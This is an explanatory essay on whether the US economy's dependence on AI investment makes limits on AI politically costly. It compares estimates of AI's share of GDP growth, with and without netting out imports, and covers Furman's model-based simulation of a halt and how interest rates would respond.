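# The political cost of limiting AI when economies depend on it, and whether recessions would end the limits

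## The argument that AI has become too important to the economy to limit

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of the largest areas of business investment in the United States. In May 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would together invest $805 billion that year, nearly double the 2025 level and about three times the 2024 level (Suresh, *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP*, 2026). Much of the money pays for data centres, which house the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Campaigners, researchers and the heads of some AI companies have asked for public rules that would slow, cap or block the building, training or release of AI. The term "AI limit" covers all such rules, from a pause in training to a ban on new data centres.

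One objection to limiting AI is that the country now depends on the AI boom for its growth, so limits would do too much economic damage. The objection is partly economic and partly political, and it relies on a few terms from national accounting.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a given period. Statisticians add up household spending, business investment, government purchases and exports, then subtract imports, because a server made in Taiwan adds nothing to American production. AI enters the investment part of GDP mainly as capital expenditure (capex), which is companies' spending on things that last for years, such as buildings, machines and software.

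Economists split GDP growth into contributions, which measure how much each category of spending added to or subtracted from the change in GDP. In the first quarter of 2026, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 2%. According to *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026), computers and similar equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of that, and consumer spending contributed 1.08. Other items brought the total back down to 2. Consumer spending contributed less even though it made up 68.1% of GDP, because a large category adds little to growth when it barely rises. If the AI companies kept their spending flat next year, its contribution would drop to zero, even though the same number of builders would still be at work. If they cut their spending, the contribution would turn negative.

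A recession is a broad fall in output and employment that lasts for months. Newspapers often define it as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, but in the United States a committee at the private National Bureau of Economic Research formally declares recessions using broader evidence. Slow growth is not a recession, though it can still hurt. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, a presentation for the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, Bivens puts the economy's sustainable growth rate at probably under 2% a year. At that rate, a shock of one percentage point would take the economy halfway to a recession, and unemployment would start to rise.

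### What David Sacks said

The most direct advocate of the argument is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. In November 2025, he wrote on X that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth. He added, "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards."

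Half of GDP growth is much less than half of GDP. If GDP grows by 2% and one category supplies half of that growth, the category has added one percentage point to GDP growth. The press sometimes confused the two. Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025) gave the figure as nearly half of GDP.

The November post did not mention AI limits. Investment can fall because a government forbids it or because investors lose confidence, and some readers thought Sacks was preparing for a rescue of the industry. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, treats the post as an early, veiled plea for public money. Sacks rejected that reading the next day. Earlier in the month he had ruled out a federal bailout, saying that if one company failed, others would take its place,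 as Tangermann reported in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. The two positions are broadly compatible, since the loss of one firm differs from a fall in the whole sector's spending.

Others shared Sacks's diagnosis. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, told clients in December 2025 that private fixed investment was rising "only due to AI-related spending", and Deutsche Bank called such investment critical to GDP growth, according to Fortune (2025).

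In May 2026, after leaving his White House post, Sacks used the diagnosis to argue against limiting AI. He wrote that AI had supplied 75% of growth in the first quarter, a figure that matches the official data only if all spending on computers, software and research counts as AI. He granted that polls might show AI to be unpopular, but said that growth was popular and that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." He had made much the same argument in a meeting with technology leaders and lawmakers towards the end of his time in office, when he attacked attempts to slow AI, saying they would damage growth.

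Read literally, the May sentence overstates the loss. Subtracting 1.52 percentage points from 2% growth leaves about half a point, so the economy would still grow, though weakly. Even with zero growth, the country would produce as much as it did the year before. But the subtraction can also understate the loss, because a complete stop would remove existing AI spending as well as the increase.

The political writer Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, objects to subtracting AI while holding the rest of the economy fixed, because the builders, electricity and capital that AI now absorbs would not otherwise sit idle. Much depends on what share of these resources would move to other uses, and how quickly, which is an empirical question.

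Sacks's position in September 2026 is a little hard to reconcile with this argument. After Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, Sacks told Anthropic and its rival OpenAI to go ahead, since they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he rejected an exemption from antitrust law and a government approval process. He considered product liability, under which people can sue the maker of a defective product, discipline enough. Days later he repeated that no new regulation was needed, Rozen (2026) reported in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'*. Yet GDP falls by the same amount whether a company chooses to withhold a dollar of capex or a law forbids it. Either Sacks doubts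 that the companies would slow down very far, or his case against limits rests less on lost growth than on who gets to decide.

### Two claims

A reader of Yglesias's newsletter put the worry more fully than Sacks did. The reader asked whether a slowdown would burst the AI bubble and sink the economy, and whether political incentives would then force everyone to keep racing. These two claims need separate tests.

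The first claim is that the more a country's growth, share prices and tax revenue come from AI, the more its government loses by restraining it. Sacks plainly believes this. The second claim is that a recession would make governments drop costly limits they already had. Sacks warned that a fall in AI investment could cause a recession, but he did not predict what a government with limits in force would do in one, whether it was caused by an unrelated shock, a collapse of AI investment or AI's displacement of workers.

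Limits on AI could be expensive without a recession ending them, for example if people still remembered a serious AI accident. Governments might also drop limits that cost the economy almost nothing, because ministers in a recession want to show that they are helping business.

### Kinds of cost

The economic cost of a limit is the income or output a country loses because of it, after allowing for the other uses people find for their labour and money. This cost can be a forgone gain, meaning income or growth that would have come without the limit, or a realised loss, meaning a fall from what people already have, such as a lost job or a lower share price.

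Sacks argues that most of AI's value is still to come. He wrote in May that capital spending pays only for the "token factories" (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). He expects the software they produce to raise productivity everywhere, and thinks the returns will probably dwarf the investment. If he is right, the largest economic loss from a limit would be future gains that never happened. That loss could be enormous, but people would notice it far less than a lost job, because hardly anyone would know about a pay rise they would otherwise have received years later.

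Share prices depend on expected profits. A rule that costs a company nothing this year but reduces the profits investors expect in ten years can therefore lower the value of a pension account the day the rule is announced.

Political cost is the votes, donations, investment or elite support that a government expects to lose by keeping a limit. A small economic loss may have a high political cost if it involves closing a big building site in a marginal district, while a large loss spread thinly over the future may have almost none.

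### What each kind of limit puts at stake

| Limit | What the rule does | Money at stake first |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Bars new construction in a town, a state or a country | Building wages and contracts, orders for chips and power equipment |
| Training pause | Forbids training models above a set size or ability for a time | Spending on training, expected income from the next models |
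| Cap on the pace of capability growth | Lets training go on, but holds companies below an agreed level until safety work catches up | Income from better models, which arrives later |
| Pre-release review | Requires tests of a finished model, with or without a power to refuse it | Sales during the review, or all sales of a refused model |
| Compliance duties | Demand risk assessments, incident reports or access for outside evaluators | Staff time and fees |

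The moratorium comes closest to what Sacks describes, because it stops construction at once and takes work from people who already have it. The American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group that Bove cites, counted nearly 2,800 data centres announced or under construction in the United States. It expected them to create about 700,000 permanent jobs and 4.7 million temporary ones. These numbers are best read as a ceiling, since the group has an interest in the outcome, and the ratio of temporary to permanent jobs matters more than the totals. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, find that the local benefits of a typical large data centre decline substantially once construction ends. A moratorium therefore does most of its damage early, and to jobs that would soon have ended anyway.

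A training pause would affect the economy more slowly. Companies could keep selling their existing models and would still need data centres to run them. But they would lose the next generation of models, and investors are funding today's data centres partly for what they hope those models will earn. A long pause could also stop construction, even without a ban on building, if lenders withdrew their funding.

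Few of the people now proposing limits from inside the industry want a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that pacing does not mean halting model training. He proposes that companies take time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, and he thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes one way to pace development that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the month before. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Pachocki proposed this as a voluntary commitment, and it would become an AI limit only if a government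 required it. Such a cap would delay the income from better models without forbidding any spending, and it is hard to say how far investors would cut back in response.

Compliance duties are the cheapest rules. Amodei wants every leading company to admit a team of evaluators with access like an employee's, similar to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law or for its competitors, so it presumably does not expect the evaluators to put it out of business. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was proposing legislation that would combine risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. He still called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also disagreed with Sacks on liability, which he wants to keep and supplement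 with regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his passages on liability with approval.

The cost of review before release is the hardest to estimate. A two-week test costs a company two weeks of sales, but a reviewer who can refuse approval and has no deadline could cost it everything it spent on the model, and investors would know that before the first review began. A rule's terms are therefore a better guide to its cost than its label. Still, "stopping progress" describes a pause or a construction ban far better than it describes a safety test, and an estimate of what a halt would cost is of little use in estimating the cost of milder rules.

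### From economic cost to political cost

A limit on AI normally becomes politically damaging only if people lose something because of it, notice the loss, and blame the limit rather than the central bank or their employer. Officials also have to respond to those people.

Suppose a state stops issuing permits for new data centres for two years. The economic effects may not force it to lift the moratorium. The state's output may hardly change, because the electricians who would have wired the data centres go straight to work on a hospital and a power line that had been short of workers. There may be a loss that falls mostly on people who don't vote in the state, because the crews would have come from elsewhere, the chips from Taiwan, and the profits would have gone to shareholders around the world. Local electricians may lose work but blame a rise in interest rates that same month. Or they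 may loudly and correctly blame the moratorium, and the governor may keep it because more voters worry about their electricity bills than work in construction.

Sacks's remark that growth is popular even if AI is not amounts to a prediction that voters will feel the slowdown, trace it to the limit and punish whoever imposed it. Officials respond to the political damage they expect, so one who believes that a limit would subtract AI's contribution from growth may drop the limit before it has harmed anyone. Yglesias suspects that this happened in Washington. He says the belief that growth would be far lower without data-centre construction seems to explain why the Trump administration became the industry's strongest supporter, when it could have offered voters some reassurance about electricity prices.

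## How much of economic growth comes from AI investment

Economists and commentators have made widely different estimates of AI's share of recent American growth, including 92%, 75%, about a third and basically zero. Nearly all of them used the same official accounts, so much of the disagreement comes from what they chose to count.

### The arithmetic of a contribution

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US national accounts, adds up GDP like this:

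GDP = C + I + G + X − M

GDP is the sum of consumer spending, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. An imported server adds the same amount to investment and imports, so GDP does not change.

A category's contribution to growth, in percentage points, is roughly its share of GDP in the earlier period multiplied by its own growth rate:

contribution = share of GDP × growth rate of the category

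Suppose a country produces $1,000 billion a year and spends 4% of that, or $40 billion, on AI equipment and software. The next year this spending rises by 25% to $50 billion, while GDP rises to $1,012 billion. AI spending's contribution to GDP growth is 0.04 × 25, or one percentage point. Since the economy grew by 1.2%, AI spending seems to have supplied 83% of growth, and everything else looks close to stagnant.

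Now suppose that $6 billion of the extra $10 billion went on imported servers. Subtracting those imports cuts AI's net contribution from 1 point to 0.4 points, or a third of growth. GDP growth is still 1.2%, because statisticians had already subtracted the servers when they calculated it. The first calculation subtracted them from the rest of the economy's contribution, which made it look like 0.2 points instead of 0.8.

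AI's share of growth also depends on how the rest of the economy is doing. If GDP had grown by 3% with the same AI spending, AI's share would have been 33% before subtracting imports and 13% after. If everything else had shrunk, the share could have passed 100%. It is therefore safer to compare AI's contributions in percentage points than as shares of growth.

BEA publishes quarterly growth at an annual rate, meaning how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. BEA's (2026) first estimate of 2% growth for the first quarter of 2026 meant that output had risen by 0.5% during the quarter. A few large shipments of servers can therefore substantially change AI investment's contribution to quarterly growth.

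### Estimates that ignore imports

The best-known estimate came from the Harvard economist Jason Furman in September 2025. He calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Excluding these two categories, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*).

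Growth was weak in that half-year, as in the example. Data available at the time showed GDP shrinking at a 0.6% annual rate in the first quarter and growing at 3.8% in the second. BEA has since revised these figures to growth of 0.1% and 4%, according to a chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The revisions raise the half-year average from 1.6% to about 2%, which would lower Furman's 92% to a little over 70% even if the investment data had not changed.

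Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used a broader definition and got a much lower share, 39% of growth. They counted information-processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction, according to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026). Gizmodo's *AI Added 'Basically Zero' to US Economic Growth Last Year* (2026) gives the 39% figure for the third quarter of 2025, but Patro and Rubinton (2026) say in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* that their analysis covers the first nine months of the year.

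The 39% share more plausibly covers the full nine months than the third quarter alone. Growth averaged 2.5% over the nine months, so 39% would be about one percentage point. In the third quarter the economy grew at 4.3%, so AI would have had to contribute 1.7 points when investment in information-processing equipment and software had slowed sharply. The strong third quarter also helps explain why the St. Louis share is less than half of Furman's, even though St. Louis uses a broader definition.

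David Sacks's figure of 75% for the first quarter of 2026 belongs with these estimates, because the 1.52 percentage points that Bove matched to it include no deduction for imports. The figure is also outdated, because it rests on BEA's first estimate of growth, and BEA (2026) now puts growth for the quarter at 2.5%. Dividing 1.52 by 2.5 gives a share of 61%.

### What happens when economists subtract imports

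American companies design most AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of them, and much of the server assembly also happens abroad. In the first quarter of 2025, US investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 104%, while imports of computers, peripherals and parts rose at 236%, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga.

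After Carpinelli and colleagues deducted those imports, technology investment's contribution to growth in the first quarter fell from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. It was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They describe this as around 20% of growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures give closer to 15%. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same quarters, although some commentators said AI had overtaken it as the main source of growth.

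Two other forecasters reached similar estimates. Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed 0.3 percentage points of the average 2.5% growth to AI-related sectors, according to Fortune (2026). The research firm Evercore ISI, which Carpinelli and colleagues cite, got a net result similar to theirs for the first half of 2025, but its figure would have been 70% if it had ignored imports.

Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, went further, saying that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025 because much of the spending raised Taiwanese and Korean GDP instead, Gizmodo reported. He was referring to investment as recorded in the official accounts. In September 2025, Goldman analysts had estimated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, a gain that the official data did not show (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*).

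The zero estimate and the Bank of Italy figures may differ partly because each side deducted different imports. Computer hardware is only about half of AI-related imports. The rest includes electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. An economist who counts cooling systems as AI investment but deducts only imported computers will overstate AI's contribution to growth.

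The national accounts may also understate AI's contribution to growth. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may misclassify some AI servers as inputs that firms use up in production, which would leave them out of investment. The accounts may also miss income that American chip designers earn from manufacturing abroad. So Goldman's estimate of zero should probably not be treated as precise.

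Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, document their method most fully, in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They add the contributions of software, computers and peripherals, data centres and power facilities, then adjust for trade in computers, peripherals and parts. The accounts do not separate servers for data centres from laptops for households, so the economists scale the trade figures by the share of capital goods in total capital and consumer goods. They use the formula above, with quarterly growth multiplied by four and a small correction for compounding.

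Soto and colleagues' result for the first quarter of 2026 has been reported in two versions. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*, by the economist Menzie Chinn, gives 0.63 percentage points out of 1.6% growth, while Axios gives 0.73 points out of 2.1%. Soto and colleagues print neither number in their text, but the growth rates show which data release each version is based on. The 1.6% rate is from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026*, released on 28 May, and the 2.1% rate is from its *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income*, released on 25 June.

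The 0.73 is therefore the later figure. BEA raised its growth estimate mainly because it lowered its estimate of imports, and the lower import estimate would also help explain the larger AI contribution. But AI's share of growth fell from 39% to 35%, because total growth rose proportionally more than AI's contribution did. The revision to 2.5% has since made both versions out of date.

The table lists these estimates with two more recent ones. Knightley (2026), an economist at the Dutch bank ING, put AI's contribution to US economic growth at one third in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated in November 2026 that AI-related investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

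| Estimate | Period | What counts as AI | Imports | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Ignored | 92% |
| Patro and Rubinton | First nine months of 2025 | The same, plus R&D and data-centre construction | Apparently ignored | 39% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Computers, peripherals and parts subtracted | 0.2 to 0.6 points a quarter; "around 20%" |
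| Hatzius, Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI investment, categories not given | Subtracted | "Basically zero" |
| Sacks | First quarter of 2026 | Matches information-processing equipment, software and R&D | Ignored | 75% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, computers, data centres, power facilities | Net imports of computers, peripherals and parts subtracted, after scaling | 0.73 of 2.1 points (35%) |
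| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres | Net imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors subtracted | 36%, rounded down to a third |
| Slok, Apollo | "Recent" growth, November 2026 | AI-related investment, categories not given | Not stated | 1.3 points |

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Knightley calculated technology's share of growth under several definitions, using the same data. When he counted all information-processing equipment, software and data centres, without deducting imports, technology accounted for 50% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Excluding medical instruments and photocopiers, which count as information-processing equipment, lowered the share to 44%, and subtracting net imports lowered it to 36%. He then rounded down to a third because some of the remaining computers and software are unrelated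 to AI.

These choices alone reduce AI investment's estimated share of growth from a half to a third. Most of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from timing. Server imports surged in early 2025, so subtracting them mattered far more then than in Knightley's twelve-month comparison. Furman also divided by the growth of an unusually weak half-year.

The national accounts have no line for AI, so no definition can fully solve the problem. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) set out competing definitions in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*. The Census Bureau's version covers systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, but an invoice for a server does not record whether it will run a chatbot or payroll software. Company accounts also mix AI with other spending. Soto and colleagues note that Amazon is consistently the largest spender among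 the big technology firms, yet servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. Warehouses and delivery take a considerable part of its capital spending.

Slok's estimate of 1.3 points is hard to compare with the others without knowing what period and categories it covers or how it treats imports. It is close to what others get before subtracting imports. A note on Apollo's February chart, *The contribution to GDP growth from AI is growing* (2026), mentions consumption by upper-income households, which suggests that the chart included some consumer spending as well as investment. If Slok's November estimate did the same, it would not be comparable with the rest of the table.

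### Growth without AI

None of these estimates shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Furman, like Yglesias, expected that other sectors would have made up for some of the lost growth. When he published the 92% figure, he reasoned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and the extra growth in other sectors could "in very rough terms" have replaced about half of what AI supplied. On that basis, the economy would have grown at a rate of 0.8% to 0.9% in the first half of 2025, which is weak but well above zero.

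There are signs that AI has displaced other investment. Business investment outside technology and housing fell year on year for six consecutive quarters up to early 2026, according to Knightley. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% while housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). The economist Dean Baker thinks competition for workers and materials now matters more than interest rates. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), he cites reports that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and notes that computer equipment became more expensive that quarter, at a rate of 13.1%.

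But AI did not cause all of this weakness. Knightley blames the housing slump on mortgage rates and high house prices, and attributes part of the fall in other technology construction to the end of a federal subsidy programme for chip factories. Baker mentions the deportation of construction workers. A halt to data-centre building would free electricians, but it would not make houses affordable to buyers facing high mortgage rates.

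Investment figures can also understate AI's importance to growth. They leave out what data centres produce once running, and the extra spending by households whose shares have risen. Carpinelli and colleagues also measured growth from the production side, by adding up the output of the computer manufacturing, data-processing and computer-services industries. Those industries contributed 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points in the first two quarters of 2025, or about 40% of growth. Not all of that output was AI, but it includes services from existing data centres, which could keep running under a construction moratorium or a training pause.

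For a government considering a halt to new building, the net figures are still a better starting point than the gross ones, because orders for foreign servers would fall along with domestic spending. The spending that stays in the country is mainly on construction. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Chinn suggests that investment in computers and software may do little to stimulate the wider economy, with data centres and power stations as the exception. A moratorium would affect those projects, although the buildings account for less of a data centre's value than the equipment inside them.

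Imports would also soften the effect of a collapse in investment. Apollo's *Macroeconomic Indicators & Trends* estimates that the data-centre buildout has been growing by 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year and warns that it could shrink as quickly. It compares this with housing investment, which fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3% by the end of 2008 and made the recession severe. But American homebuilding relies mostly on domestic labour and materials, so a dollar cut from server purchases reduces domestic production much less than a dollar cut from homebuilding. Estimating how much less, after interest rates and other spending adjust, requires an economic model such as the one Furman used in November 2026.

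### Whether AI's share of growth is rising

AI spending is clearly rising, but its share of economic growth after subtracting imports is not clearly rising. By Knightley's broadest measure, AI spending accounted for 50% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, above the four-quarter average of 47%. After subtracting imports, the share was 36%, slightly below an average of 37%.

Quarterly figures vary too much to show a trend. The Federal Reserve economists' method puts AI investment's net contribution to growth at only 0.14 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025, after subtracting imports from a gross contribution of 0.75, Axios reported. The net contribution in the next quarter was 0.73, about five times as large.

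Chinn attributes even less growth to AI. In *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (Econbrowser, August 2026), he judged that AI-related investment and imports roughly cancelled out in every quarter except the second. Unlike the Federal Reserve economists, he subtracts imported semiconductors as well as computers, and he does not reduce the total to account for consumer goods. He probably subtracts too much, since some of those imports never reach a data centre, and he also leaves out data-centre construction.

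In the latest data, BEA raised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because the AI buildout and software investment were stronger than it had thought, Brown reported. BEA also raised its estimate of AI-related imports, and Econbrowser found that these again subtracted about as much from growth as the investment added. By that count, purchases of computers and software added almost nothing, on net, to growth in one of the strongest quarters of the boom.

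AI spending has kept rising even though its share of growth has been flat. Investment in equipment and intellectual property, which includes software, was about 0.8 percentage points higher as a share of GDP in the first quarter of 2026 than in 2024, according to a Federal Reserve note described by EconoTimes. That share was still slightly below its 2000 peak. A government that postponed a halt to AI investment would therefore have more spending to lose each year it waited, even if AI's share of growth never rose.

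## What models say a halt to AI investment would do

Subtracting AI's contribution from growth assumes the rest of the economy would stay the same, whereas a macroeconomic model lets interest rates, prices, hiring and other spending respond. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses one such model, FRB/US, which staff at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. Its 284 equations cover households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets.

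### Furman's simulation

Furman first measured how far spending on data-centre construction, computers and communications equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending started in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of it went on imports, including about 90% of the extra spending on computers and 10% of that on construction. He then compared the economy with and without the extra spending.

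The buildout alone had raised the level of GDP by about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. When Furman added the boom in AI share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend more, the increase in GDP grew to about 0.6% and the fall in unemployment to about 0.3 points. These effects built up over roughly two years, so the effect on growth in any one year was smaller.

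Imports account for nearly all of the gap between companies' spending and the rise in GDP. A quarter of 1.3% is about 0.3%, so GDP rose by roughly the amount that companies spent at home. People who earned money from the buildout spent some of it, but higher interest rates discouraged spending elsewhere, and these two effects seem to have cancelled out.

The model is basically symmetric, so Furman could also estimate what would happen if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which he describes as "nothing resembling a recession". By Bivens's measure, a one-point shock takes the economy halfway to a recession, so the first year's loss would take it a quarter of the way.

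That simulation returns data-centre spending to its old trend, but a strict ban could take it lower. Total spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment is about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, though much of that would survive a ban because it includes ordinary office computers. People in the model also form expectations from past patterns in the data, whereas people would hear about a sudden ban immediately. Investors might sell at once, and mortgage rates might fall sooner than in the model if lenders expected the Fed to cut interest rates.

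Furman calls FRB/US "just one model, not the definitive truth" and asks whether the symmetric prediction is right. Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom's Impact*, recommends the exercise to readers who want a more general equilibrium view, one in which different markets adjust to each other.

Other economists expect much worse. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate, told Columbia Business School, which reported that AI infrastructure was driving nearly all US growth by late 2025. In Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, Noah Smith calls the buildout the one thing keeping the country afloat. But AI's share of growth does not by itself show that a halt would cause a recession, because imports could fall along with investment, and the workers and money could be used elsewhere.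 University of Hawaiʻi's *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reaches the same conclusion as Furman, that growth would be slower but the country would not be in recession.

The cost of a halt would rise if governments waited. Data-centre spending above trend is on course to reach 1.6% of GDP by the end of 2026. Furman estimates that if it stayed there, the buildout alone would make GDP about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028. If it kept growing by another 0.5% of GDP a year, the figure would be 0.7%, more than double today's. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection suggests further growth. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) gives his total for 2025 to 2032 as $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year.

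### How interest rates soften the loss

The Fed raises interest rates when spending exceeds what the economy can produce, and it lowers them when spending falls short. Inflation is now above the Fed's 2% target, and the economy is close to what the Fed considers full employment. Extra demand from AI companies therefore pushes rates up, and people borrow less for homes and businesses. If the AI demand went away, rates could be lower and some of that borrowing would return, an effect economists call monetary offset.

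The Fed raised rates in September 2026 and held them at 3.75% to 4% in October. Almost all officials at the October meeting expected further increases to be appropriate, and many said demand from the AI buildout was raising the prices of technology goods, according to *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Traders put the odds of a quarter-point rise in December at about 96%.

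AI companies barely respond to higher interest rates because they expect such large returns. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, told clients that the Fed could offset oil prices and AI demand only by creating "near-recessionary conditions" in the parts of the economy that do respond, Lichtenberg reported. A construction limit would reduce AI demand directly, and so spare some borrowers there. After voters approved local restrictions on data centres in November, the analyst David Rosenberg asked how much the weaker growth outlook that resulted would affect the Fed's decisions.

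Investment data fit this account fairly well. Private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, despite the AI boom, because the shares for housing and other construction have fallen, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). Furman finds that private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Cost-adjusted spending on factory construction fell by 22% in a year. AI caused only part of this weakness, so a halt would not bring back all of the lost investment.

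A halt would also ease pressure on some prices. In the Fed staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that prices of data-centre inputs such as memory chips have risen steeply. Software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation, the rate for all goods and services. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that smartphone prices rose in October 2026 at the fastest pace on record.

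The effect on electricity prices is slower. Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026) estimate in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* that data centres would add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual inflation in 2030. That is a small part of overall inflation, but households see it on their monthly electricity bills.

Lower interest rates would take time to offset the lost AI investment. Furman assumed that the Fed would adjust rates gradually, and even after mortgages became cheaper, builders would need more than a few months to finish new houses. Electricians could lose data-centre work well before there were jobs for them in housing or factory construction. A limit that took effect in stages would give the Fed and the building trade longer to adjust.

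### A halt during a recession

The offset works only while the Fed has room to cut interest rates. With rates at 3.75% to 4%, it could cut by almost four points before reaching zero. Between September 2007 and December 2008, it cut by about five points and could then go no lower. After that, it can buy bonds, but the results are less predictable. Whether the offset would still work in a recession depends on the recession's cause.

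An oil shock raises inflation and destroys jobs, so the Fed may keep rates high during the downturn. This is close to the situation in late 2026, with war in the Middle East holding oil above $100 a barrel. Less AI demand would then make it easier for the Fed to cut rates, and the cuts would still offset the lost demand. But a government that halted AI investment would be removing one of the few strong sources of demand. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) credits AI investment with offsetting the energy shock worldwide, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026).

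If a collapse in AI investment caused the recession, a construction ban would block projects that investors had already abandoned, so it would reduce output only slightly at that point, even if interest rates were at zero. The political risk to the ban would come later, when the industry tried to recover and blamed the ban for holding it back.

The offset is weakest if AI replaces workers faster than they find other jobs. Companies might still be building data centres while unemployed households cut their spending, inflation fell and the Fed ran out of room to cut interest rates. Suppose data-centre spending above trend was 1.6% of GDP, a quarter of it went to domestic producers, and a government stopped it all. The direct loss would be 0.4% of GDP. If, for illustration, every lost dollar led people to spend another 50 cents less, the total loss would be 0.6% of GDP. That is too small to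 cause a recession, but it would make an existing one worse. The limit might, however, slow the replacement of workers that had caused the recession.

Congress could also make up for lost demand by spending more or cutting taxes. Bivens thinks AI-related spending could reverse quickly and recommends this kind of "very standard Keynesian recession response". Legislators would have to agree to it, and the government would need to borrow more while tax revenue was falling.

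### Jobs in the buildout

The American labour force is about 170 million people. If a halt put, for illustration, 300,000 construction workers out of work and none found another job, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. Furman estimates about 0.1 points for the buildout alone, but his estimate covers the whole economy and allows for jobs that higher interest rates prevented elsewhere.

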